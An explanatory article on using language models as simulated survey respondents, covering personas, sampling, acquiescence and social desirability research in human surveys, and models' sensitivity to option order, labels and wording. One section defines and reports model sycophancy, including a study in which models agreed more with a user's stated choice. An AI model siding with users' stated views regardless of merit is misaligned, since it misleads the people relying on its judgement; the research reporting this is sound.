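# Why language-model survey respondents answer the same question differently, and the problem of acquiescence

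## How a language model acts as a survey respondent

Since about 2022, some survey researchers have put their questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as to people. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, asks a question, and records the reply as that person's answer. The model is called a simulated respondent, and the description is its persona. Researchers use simulated respondents to test questionnaires before paying for human interviews, to estimate answers that real respondents never gave, and to populate simulations of events such as a small-town election.

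Simulating survey respondents with a language model is cheap. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) put 27 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study, to 60,360 simulated Singaporeans for about $600. But a simulated respondent may give a different answer when the researcher rewords the question, reorders the options or changes the surrounding text. One suspected reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, but the evidence conflicts. Some tests find that models lean towards yes, others find that they lean towards no, and others find that the direction depends on the model.

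### From prompt to tallied answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many Americans agree with the statement "Citizens have a duty to vote". One persona describes a 58-year-old retired nurse in Ohio who attends church and calls herself a moderate. The model receives this description as part of a longer text, the prompt. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual prompt as an instruction, the demographic profile, a few answers the respondent has already given to other questions, and then the new question with its options. The earlier answers serve as a kind of memory, and many studies leave them out. In Li and colleagues' prompts for the World Values Survey, the context around the question averaged about 491 tokens, compared with 71 for the question itself.

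A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically 50,000 to 200,000 (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Argyle, Busby and colleagues write this as p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) in *Out of One, Many* (2022), the paper that introduced much of the method. In their example, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". A persona works in the same way, in that the words about the nurse raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others.

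If the model gives "Agree" a probability of 0.70 and "Disagree" 0.30, software draws one of the two at random with those weights. If the answer runs to several tokens, the software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the step. The researcher's code then matches the finished text to one of the options, adds it to the tally and moves on to the next persona. After a thousand personas, the share of "Agree" answers in the tally is the estimate for the population.

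A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the nurse's 70:30 split stays the same. It becomes about 84:16 at T = 0.5 and about 60:40 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely option approaches 100%. Argyle and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and Lam and colleagues used 1.0, while *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used 0.6 for two models and 1.0 for a third.

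The evidence is mixed on how much temperature matters. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated complete samples from GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and found almost no change in the averages or the spread. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature worsened the match with human answers under every prompting method it tried. These results could both hold if some models' probabilities are more lopsided than others' to begin with. A split of 999 to 1 is still about 97 to 3 at T = 2, so changing the temperature has little effect when the probabilities are very lopsided.

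A researcher who can see the model's probabilities may also skip the draw and record the 0.70 directly. Argyle and colleagues did this to predict votes. They had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald" and their variant spellings, did the same for the other candidate, and rescaled the totals. In another study in the paper, they drew short answers and coded any that didn't exactly match a listed option as missing.

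The choice of procedure affects the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight procedures over 32 million simulated answers from ten models. Reading the probabilities of the first token did poorly with smaller models. This method can also miss the answer, because a reply may open with "My answer is" before it gives an option. Using software to restrict the model's output to a valid option produced the closest match to individual people's answers on most of the surveys tested.

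The probabilities depend on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as adapting the model to a question-and-answer format. Preference training uses comparisons between replies to make the preferred kind more probable. Some developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores replies, while others train the language model on them directly. Argyle and colleagues used the original GPT-3, a base model. Most models in current survey research have also had instruction and preference training.

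The training that follows pretraining seems to narrow a model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 20 survey questions as each of five personas, fifty times per question, at a temperature of 1.0. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all fifty answers were the same. They also asked models to produce random answers in stated proportions, and measured the error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish every training stage, the error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Base models also did this task poorly, but better than the versions trained further.

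Such steadiness is a fault here because the persona stands for everyone who fits a short description, and retired nurses in Ohio, for example, don't all hold the same view of voting. It need not be a fault in a persona that stands for one individual. When Jang and colleagues dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for the whole population, its error against the human results fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

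### Two kinds of simulated respondent

In silicon sampling, the researcher asks many persona-conditioned copies of a model a survey question in order to estimate a population's answers. The tally can stand for a population only if the mix of personas does, and the authors of web text are not a cross-section of any country. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their personas from the American National Election Studies, a national survey, and built one simulated respondent for each human one. In symbols, the share holding view V is

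P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

where B is a backstory and the sum runs over all backstories. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people. The model supplies P(V | B), what people with a given backstory think, and if it gets that wrong, a better mix of personas will not put it right.

In the vote study, the model gave Donald Trump an average probability of 0.432 in 2016, close to the 0.477 among the human respondents. However, the personas included party and ideology, which strongly predict a vote. Among people who leaned to neither party, the model's 2020 predictions matched reported votes only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Lam and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, to make 30 copies of each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents. They found the average answers moderately faithful but the spread of opinion too small.

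In most of this work, researchers ask the model one question at a time and clear its context in between, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Lam and colleagues found this approach in 66 of 75 preprints. Some researchers build personas from long interviews rather than demographic profiles.

A Concordia agent takes a longer route to its answer. Concordia is a software library from Google DeepMind for simulations in which language-model agents act in a shared world. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, based its agents on an idea from James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they had answered three questions:

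1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. What would someone like me do here?

The agent's long-term memory is a store of short texts about its past and what it has observed. For each question, the software retrieves relevant memories and has the model write an answer. These answers go into a working memory, which becomes the prompt for the final action. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the library that likewise uses the answer to "What kind of person am I?" in the steps that follow.

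For the nurse, the model might first write that the survey is about civic life, then that she is a conscientious woman who respects institutions, and finally that such a woman would agree. When the model chooses an option, its own description of her is already part of the prompt, so any slant in that description carries over into the answer.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) ran questionnaires this way in *Persona Generators*. Their agents went through the three questions for every item, and the software reset the agent's memory after each item to prevent carry-over. The researchers then coded the answers on a five-point scale and averaged them by topic.

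The intermediate questions can change the result considerably. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) re-enacted a 1959 experiment in which participants did a dull task and were then paid to tell the next person it was enjoyable. The agents rated the task from −5 to +5 and kept no memory of being asked. Agents that went through the three questions averaged 0.94 after a payment of $5 and −0.02 after $200, which resembles the human result. Minimal agents, which ran on the same model without those questions, averaged 1.15 and 1.33. The comparison is good evidence that the added questions change answers. It is rather weak evidence that they make answers more human, because Matyas and colleagues had adjusted the scenarios until their more elaborate agents reproduced the known human pattern.

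### Response bias, acquiescence, social desirability and sycophancy

A response bias is a systematic tendency to answer according to the form of the question or answer rather than the opinion asked about. One example is favouring whichever option is listed first. Another is acquiescence, also called yea-saying, which is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it asserts.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. It depends on the statement's content, so if it favors agreeing with a statement, it favors disagreeing with the opposite one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user's views or wishes.

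The voting question separates them. Assume that most people think well of those who vote, and that each tendency acts alone:

| Tendency | "Citizens have a duty to vote" | "Citizens have no duty to vote" | "Citizens have a duty to vote", after the user has called voting optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the first option | Agree, if "agree" comes first | Agree, if "agree" comes first | Agree, if "agree" comes first |
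| Acquiescence | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Social desirability bias | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Sycophancy | No pull | No pull | Disagree |

A respondent who sincerely believes in a duty to vote would also agree with the statement and disagree with its negation. Asking both versions can therefore reveal acquiescence, but it cannot distinguish a flattering answer from an honest one.

Sycophancy is easy to confuse with acquiescence because both can produce the answer "Agree". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophantic agreement as excessive affirmation of a user's stated beliefs or preferences. Researchers usually test for it by varying a signal from the user and checking whether the model's judgment changes with it, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes in its review of the field. A bare questionnaire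 contains no such signal. Its statements are not attributed to anyone in particular, so a model that agrees with one is not necessarily being sycophantic.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured the effect of the signal by itself. The study asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. It asked about both options each time so that a model's own taste and any constant habit of answering yes would cancel out. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. This increase is a response to the user, so it doesn't explain any lean towards yes already present under the neutral question.

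### Three questions about the answers

Simulated respondents can be consistent or accurate in different senses. One test is whether repeated answers to the same prompt agree. They often do, as Jang and colleagues' runs of fifty identical answers show. But a model that agreed with every statement would also pass this test.

Another test is whether reworded questions get consistent answers. If the nurse agrees that citizens have a duty to vote, she should disagree that they have no such duty. A researcher has to ask about both statements to check this, because repeating one cannot show how she would answer the other.

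The evidence is mixed on whether simulated answers match people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work on a European survey in which naming the country in the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between items. Simulated answers can also match people's on single questions without matching how individuals combine their answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) checked whether simulated respondents covered the combinations of answers that real ones give. On both of its surveys, under the main settings, every language model did worse than a simple baseline that drew each answer independently of the others. Human respondents also acquiesce, so a simulated sample that matched their figures exactly would reproduce that bias.

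## Why people agree with survey statements

### The split-ballot experiment

Survey researchers were measuring acquiescence in people decades before anyone surveyed a language model. They usually use a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different wording of the same question. Because the assignment is random, the halves should hold similar opinions, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

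Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half of their American respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. They asked the other half whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Someone who agrees with one statement should disagree with the other. But 59.6% of the first group agreed that individuals were more to blame, and only 43.2% of the second disagreed that social conditions were, as Kalton and Schuman report in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982). The wording changed whether a majority appeared to blame individuals.

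A split ballot can show that wording matters, but not which wording is right. Researchers can check a reported wage against a payslip, but they usually have no such record for an opinion, so, as Kalton and Schuman point out, these experiments test whether answers are consistent, not whether they are true. A split ballot also can't identify the people who acquiesced, because each person saw only one wording.

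Some researchers have therefore put both a statement and its reversal to the same people. Across seven such studies, an average of 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Across ten studies, an average of 52% agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. From this and similar evidence, survey researchers in the late 1990s put the average effect at about ten percentage points. In one variant, experimenters asked no question and told people to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind, and people guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

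A split ballot can also compare an agree/disagree statement with a forced choice, a question that names the competing views and asks the respondent to pick one. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, did this in 1974 and again in 1982 with the statement "Most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, give the results:

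| Version | Men better suited, 1974 | Men better suited, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 47.0% | 37.7% |
| Forced choice | 33.1% | 24.4% |

The format changed the figure by 13 or 14 points in each year, but both versions showed a fall of about nine points over the eight years. A researcher interested only in the trend would have reached the same conclusion with either. An old agree/disagree question may therefore still be useful for measuring a trend, provided that its wording never changes.

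### Conspiracy theories and false beliefs

Acquiescence distorts survey results most when few people hold a belief. Suppose that 5% of a population believes a conspiracy theory and that 10% of everyone else agrees with it by default. The survey will then show 14.5% agreement, almost three times the true figure.

Two political scientists studied acquiescence using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They took many of the questions from published studies of conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts, and wrote a negated version of each. For instance, some respondents judged a statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged a statement that he had not. The researchers counted respondents as believers if they accepted the original statement or rejected the negated one. The original wording produced more believers on all but one question.

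Some of the gaps were very large. With the original wording, 64% of respondents appeared to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, compared with 22% with the negated wording. In another pair, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the statement that they do not need to be. Paying respondents for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the effect.

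If acquiescence affects both wordings equally, the true figure is midway between the two results, at 43%, and each wording is off by 21 points, half the 42-point gap. The researchers used this assumption to correct their estimates but acknowledged that they had not tested it.

A statement and its negation may not always be exact opposites, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 35 questions whose two versions differed by little more than the word "not". The gaps were, if anything, slightly larger. The finding also bears on earlier research, since 27 of 28 studies that had asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement used agree/disagree, true/false or yes/no answers.

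Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between groups. If one group acquiesces more than another, a survey that uses only the original wording adds the difference in acquiescence to any real difference in belief. In the American data, people were more likely to believe a news story that suited their politics. For the most widely reported fake stories, this relationship was 45% weaker with the negated wording. Very conservative and very liberal respondents both acquiesced more than people with weaker leanings, so the agree/true format exaggerates the link between strong ideology and belief in conspiracy theories.

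Angus Campbell and colleagues warned in 1960 that less educated Americans looked more authoritarian on a popular psychological scale only because they agreed with more of its statements. The new surveys at first appeared to confirm that less educated people acquiesce more, but other researchers then found a coding error. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and the analysis had treated that code as a number. Without those 14 people, the result reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most.

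To find out why, the second team repeated the experiment in 2025 on the original commercial platform and on a panel with better quality control. On the original platform the average gap was about 12 points and again grew with education. On the better panel it was about 5 points and was unrelated to education. The team concluded that careless and fraudulent respondents had produced the strange result. Some of them had presumably claimed degrees they did not have. Attention checks reduced the problem on the original platform but did not eliminate it.

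The finding on ideology came from that same platform, so it also calls for some caution. The basic effect still appeared on the better panel, but at about half the older average of ten points. A human benchmark for a model's acquiescence therefore depends on where the human answers came from.

### Politeness, deference, low effort and personal style

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) list three explanations for why people acquiesce and note that each has some empirical support. Some people may have a polite disposition and agree in order to avoid friction. Some may assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to them as someone of higher status. Others may agree to save effort.

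People who acquiesce tend to be somewhat more sociable and cooperative than average, but the relationships are weak. Most studies that looked for a link between acquiescence and conforming to other people's views or complying with their requests did not find one. If politeness were the main cause of acquiescence, we would expect stronger links.

Some people probably also have a lasting tendency to agree, whatever its origin, but this can explain only part of acquiescence. Measures of the tendency correlate at about 0.75 when researchers repeat them after a month, 0.67 after four months and only about 0.35 after four years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same rank. The tendency also carries over weakly from one topic to another, with an average correlation of 0.34 between sets of agree/disagree questions on different subjects in the same sitting. People acquiesce to a more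 similar degree on questions that are close together in the questionnaire, which looks more like a passing mood than a trait.

Studies are about evenly split on whether people of lower social status acquiesce more, as the deference account predicts. People also acquiesce more on the telephone than face to face. Deference does not easily explain this, since an interviewer in the room would seem to exert more social pressure than one on the telephone.

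The effort-saving explanation is called satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer rather than working out the best one. Jon Krosnick developed it into a theory of survey responses in 1991. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement and match the judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing, the person takes all of these steps carelessly. Most people start by looking for reasons to accept a statement, so someone who tires early will have found reasons to agree and none to disagree. In strong satisficing, the person skips the memory search and the judgement and picks whatever looks reasonable. Agreeing is an easy choice because it is the polite thing to do in conversation.

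Satisficing fits more of the evidence than the other explanations. People acquiesce more when they are tired, when questions are difficult and when researchers encourage them to guess. Acquiescence is also more common among people with weaker cognitive skills and people who dislike thinking hard. The large gaps on the low-quality online platform are at least consistent with low effort. But satisficing theory also predicts more acquiescence from people who care little about a topic or hold their opinions without much confidence, and studies that tested this prediction did not find it.

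Older evidence on education fits both satisficing and deference. In the 1982 experiment on women in politics, the agree/disagree version produced more support for the statement than the forced choice did. The difference was 22 points among people with less than twelve years of schooling, 15 points among those with exactly twelve, and 4 points among those with more. Schooling is associated with both cognitive skill and social status, so these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They do show why Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, warned that researchers could draw different conclusions about education from two forms of essentially the same question.

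### Remedies for acquiescence and their costs

The oldest remedy is a balanced scale, in which agreeing with half of the statements counts towards the trait and agreeing with the other half counts against it. A person who agrees with everything then scores in the middle of the scale instead of at the top. This keeps acquiescence from inflating the average score, but it does not recover what that person thinks.

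Another drawback of balanced scales is that reverse-keyed items confuse some respondents. Many researchers write these items by adding "not" to an existing statement, and people handle negation badly. Saris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged simple statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". They made errors on 35% of the statements containing "not" and 2% of those without it. In another experiment, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 seconds to answer one with a single negative and 7.6 seconds to answer one with two. Saris and colleagues also found in surveys of the Dutch public that agree/disagree items with a negation were less reliable than those without one.

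This is a serious objection to negated items, but it doesn't apply equally to every reverse-keyed item. "I often feel sad" reverses "I rarely feel sad" without a "not". But such pairs are seldom exact opposites, and a person who feels sad now and then could reasonably reject both. Researchers therefore have to choose between exact reversals that are hard to read and approximate ones that are easier.

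Misreading reversed statements also makes acquiescence harder to measure. A person who enjoys parties but overlooks the "not" in "I do not enjoy parties" will agree with both that statement and "I enjoy parties", which looks like a habit of agreeing, or yea-saying. A person who dislikes parties and makes the same mistake will disagree with both, which looks like nay-saying.

Item-specific questions avoid statements altogether. The researcher asks how often people are happy, with options from never to always, instead of asking whether they agree that "I am generally a happy person". This removes the assertion that people might accept out of habit. Respondents also no longer have to translate a judgement about happiness into a degree of agreement, a step that can go wrong. Someone who is always happy may disagree with "generally", and Saris and colleagues imagine a man who loves his wife and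 therefore rejects the statement that he likes her.

Willem Saris and Jon Krosnick returned to the comparison with further co-authors in *Comparing questions with agree/disagree response options to questions with item-specific response options* (2010). They used experiments in the European Social Survey, which runs in many countries. Each respondent answered the same questions twice, in different formats and about an hour apart, and the researchers varied the formats between random groups. A statistical model then separated the answers into parts:

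Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

Here Y is the recorded answer, e is random error and T is the answer without that error. T combines the person's opinion, F, with their habitual reaction to the question format, M. The weights h, v and m show how strongly T, F and M contribute. When every variable except the error is standardized, h² is the question's reliability and v² is its validity. Their product is the question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in opinion. For example, a question with a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.9 has a quality of 0.72. Acquiescence would appear in M, because it pulls a person's answers the same way on every agree/disagree item.

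The study concluded that agree/disagree questions gave lower-quality answers than comparable item-specific ones. In *The Choice of Response Scales*, the Sociometric Research Foundation draws on this study and a later one to call item-specific scales "much better" in most countries, but this is not independent confirmation because the foundation is Saris's own. UWSC, the University of Wisconsin's survey centre, sees advantages in item-specific questions but calls the evidence for their superiority "more mixed than one might expect". Studies before 2005 also had conflicting results. The American National Election Studies has nonetheless adopted the item-specific format, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

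Item-specific questions also take more work to write and ask. A researcher can print one agree/disagree scale above twenty statements, whereas questions about frequency, importance and quality each need their own options. The case for item-specific questions is probably also weaker than the problem of acquiescence alone would suggest. Saris and colleagues raise the possibility that people acquiesce mainly when they have no opinion. Such people might answer an item-specific question at random, and a balanced set of agree/disagree items would at least make them easier to spot.

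Forced choice also removes the one-sided assertion, but it can change the question. In the experiment on women in politics, the forced-choice version let people say that men and women were equally suited, a possibility the agree/disagree version did not mention. Some of the 14-point difference in 1974 may therefore have come from people who found a better description of their view rather than from less acquiescence. Kalton and Schuman make a similar point about other experiments in which the alternative introduced a new issue. They also found that just adding "or oppose" to "Do you favour X?" usually made little difference.

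### Social desirability and privacy

Researchers can easily mistake social desirability bias for acquiescence. Most people like to say they are honest and kind, so if a questionnaire contains more flattering statements than unflattering ones, they will agree more often than they disagree, even if they have no general tendency to agree.

Sadurska (2021), in *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?*, tried to separate the two. She gave a personality test to 703 Americans, who answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Half saw the agreeing options at the top of the list and half saw them at the bottom. The order made almost no difference, with average answers of 0.36 and 0.32. Desirability mattered far more. Agreement rose by 0.9 points with each step from an undesirable trait to a neutral one to a desirable one. With desirability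 and order accounted for, the remaining lean towards agreement was only 0.2 points.

Sadurska suggests that people may feel less pressure to agree on an anonymous website than with an interviewer. She found no order effect, which shows that people did not simply take the top option. But they could still have saved effort by agreeing wherever "agree" appeared, so this result is weaker evidence against satisficing than Sadurska claims. The large effect of desirability is also ambiguous, as Sadurska acknowledges, because many people who claim good traits really have them.

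Psychologists divide social desirability into two parts: impression management, which is a deliberate attempt to look good to someone else, and self-deception, which is an honest but overly flattering view of oneself. Privacy should reduce impression management, because it needs an audience, but should have much less effect on self-deception, because the respondent sincerely holds the false belief.

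Voting illustrates how hard it is to tell impression management from self-deception. More people report having voted than the official returns show, and at least some of them seem to be misremembering rather than lying. Such mistakes are neither impression management nor quite self-deception. Attempts to make people comfortable about admitting that they had not voted failed to reduce the overreporting. A warning that people often confuse one election with another, together with a request to think carefully, did reduce it, and the warning helped more the longer ago the election was. People who wrongly report voting also tend to be habitual voters who missed the latest election.

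For embarrassing behaviour, survey researchers have long tried to increase privacy with numbered answer cards and sealed ballots. A more elaborate method is randomised response, an indirect form of questioning that Warner introduced in 1965. A random device decides which of two questions a person answers, and the interviewer never learns which one it was. Suppose that a spinner gives 70% of respondents the statement "I have driven drunk" and 30% the statement "I have never driven drunk". If π is the share of people who have driven drunk, the expected share of yes answers is

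0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π.

If 38% answer yes, then π is (0.38 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 20%. The researcher learns the share for the whole group, but a yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it.

Kalton and Schuman review several experiments in which randomised response produced more reports of abortion and drug use than ordinary questions did. In a study of people charged with drunken driving, the added privacy clearly helped but did not eliminate under-reporting. Respondents failed to report 35% of the charges under randomised response, compared with an average of 48% across face-to-face interviews, telephone interviews and self-completed questionnaires.

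Randomised response also makes estimates much less precise. In the spinner example, a survey would need about nine times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question with honest answers. The method makes it harder to relate answers to respondents' age, income or other characteristics. For these reasons, Kalton and Schuman recommend it only for very sensitive subjects where an overall estimate is enough.

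Charles Cannell and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked respondents for more effort instead of offering them more privacy. Their interviewers told people to search their memories carefully, commented on how well they were doing and asked them to commit themselves to accurate answers. In a small study of media habits, 38% of people interviewed this way said they had read the previous day's editorial page, compared with 55% in an ordinary interview. They reported reading an average of 2.9 books in three months, compared with 5.3. But 86% said they had watched television the day before, compared with 66%. Reporting less reading and more television was less flattering in both cases, and a simple push towards yes or no could not have lowered one and raised the other. The researchers had no outside records to confirm that the answers were also more accurate, and the method made interviews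 longer and required extra interviewer training.

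## Why the same question gets different answers

A simulated respondent's answer can change because the software draws a different answer from the same probabilities, or because a change in the setup alters the probabilities. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, similarly separate the randomness of drawing words from prompt brittleness, a model's sensitivity to the wording of a request. Researchers can make the random variation as small as they like by adding simulated respondents, but this doesn't reduce the effect of changes in the setup.

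### Random draws

Suppose a model agrees that "Citizens have a duty to vote" with probability 0.60. When the researcher rewords the statement as "Voting is a duty of citizenship", the probability falls to 0.45. If n agents answer one of these versions, the share who agree will vary from run to run with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the probability of agreeing. With 100 agents and the original wording, this is 4.9 percentage points, so two runs of the same survey could easily return 55% and 64%. With 10,000 agents it is about half a point.

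The gap between the wordings is still 15 points, more than twenty times its standard error of 0.7 points. Even a million agents would not close it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers each wording.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but makes the wording effect look larger, because the original wording now yields 100% agreement and the reworded one yields none. A researcher who tried only the original wording might report a consensus when the model's probability of agreeing was only 60%.

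*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that many robustness tests use a temperature of zero and a single answer per wording. Such tests exaggerate small shifts in an answer's probability that cross the halfway mark and miss large ones that do not. For example, they would show no change if the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55.

Adding wordings helps more than adding agents. Say that the probability of agreeing varies across equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of τ, and that the researcher divides n draws among k randomly chosen wordings. The variance of the overall estimate is then roughly

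τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n.

In the voting example, τ is about 0.075, since the two wordings each lie 7.5 points from their midpoint. With 10,000 draws on one wording, the typical error is about 7.5 points, but spreading those draws over ten wordings reduces it to about 2.4 points. This is only the error in estimating the model's average answer, which may still differ from what people think.

### Option order and labels

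In a multiple-choice survey, a model usually answers with a letter or number. Its probability of producing "A" depends partly on the content of option A and partly on the letter itself, which is common in training text. An option's position in the list can also matter.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, to 43 models. They gave the models no personas and read the probabilities of the answer letters. One question asked whether "this person" had given birth in the past year. In their illustration, the model favors option A whether it stands for "yes" or "no". With "yes" as option A and "no" as option B, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, which is 88% yes when rescaled to sum to one. With the options swapped, it gives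 A 0.80 and B, now "yes", 0.15, which is 16% yes.

They measured this pull as

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where k is the number of options and the probability is an average over all possible orders. The illustration gives an A-bias of about 0.36, and the maximum with two options is 0.5. Every model they tested had a substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest. The bias also remained when they moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it was not just a preference for the first option.

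Averaging over the orders cancels these pulls, but the averaged answers did not closely resemble public opinion. In the birth example, the average is 52% yes, although few people give birth in any one year. Base models' adjusted answers were close to an even split on every question. Instruction-tuned models departed further from an even split, but usually not in the direction of the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were nearer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

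This result undermines a common way of deciding whose opinions a model represents. If a model's answers are nearly even, they will most resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in several opinion surveys.

The finding is weaker evidence about simulated respondents with personas. Without a persona, "this person" referred to nobody, and an even split is reasonable when there is no information. The models also date from 2019 to 2024. The evidence on option order and labels is harder to dismiss, because swapping two options should not change the answer even when a model has no information about the person.

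Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the effect of the options' labels from the effect of their order. They showed GPT-4 a reference set of items, such as five countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to it. They wrote each question in 32 versions, varying the order of the sets, the order of the labels, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether it asked for an explanation.

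An unbiased respondent would choose each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time, and it chose the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time. In the most biased version, where the first option was labelled B, it chose that option 92% of the time.

Attempts to fix one bias sometimes worsened another. Replacing letters with symbols reduced the label's influence but raised the share of first-option choices from 54% to 73%. Asking for an explanation weakened both biases but removed neither. In a follow-up experiment, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions did work, in that the model then chose each set half the time.

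These percentages probably overstate what would happen in an opinion survey. Brucks and Toubia filled the sets at random, so the model usually had little reason to prefer one, and even a weak bias could decide the answer. Such a bias should matter less when the model strongly favors one answer.

The direction of the order effect also varies. In the similarity task, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both tended to choose the first option. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question in its original form and in eleven altered versions, 25 times each, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. But all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama-3.1-8B the frequency rose by more than 2,000%, so the model must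 have chosen the option less than 5% of the time when it came first.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found that a small model was biased towards later options. Reversing the answer scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a normalised scale. The effect appeared both when the prompt included personas and when the model had been trained to imitate particular groups, so it probably came from the underlying model.

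Newer models still differ in which option position they favour. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas with a design that separates the effect of an option's position from the effect of the words "yes" and "no". Google's two models tended to favour the first option, while all the sizeable position effects in Anthropic's Claude models favoured the last. Changing the answer labels could reverse the direction of a model's bias. A correction estimated for one model and format could therefore make another model's answers worse.

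### Wording, typing errors and spacing

Rewording a question changes the tokens the model uses to compute its answer. Two phrases that mean the same to a person may have appeared in different kinds of text during training, so they may lead to different answers. Misspelling a word often splits it into unfamiliar tokens. Even an extra space can change the input, because many models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it.

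Rupprecht and colleagues extended earlier work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who had also tested typing errors. For each altered question, they checked whether a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as its 25 answers to the original. The distributions often matched on more than half of the questions for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro, but on fewer than 5% on average for Llama-3.2-1B. Paraphrasing the whole question changed most models' answers more than replacing five words with synonyms. Combining a paraphrase with a reversed answer scale changed the answers most in eight of the nine models.

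The small models' scores are partly due to random sampling. If a model has a fixed 60:40 preference between two options, two sets of 25 answers will match exactly only about one time in nine, even when the wording stays the same. Small models also gave more varied answers to repeated questions, so they would have failed this test more often anyway. The typing errors were also severe, with mistakes in half the words of one published example.

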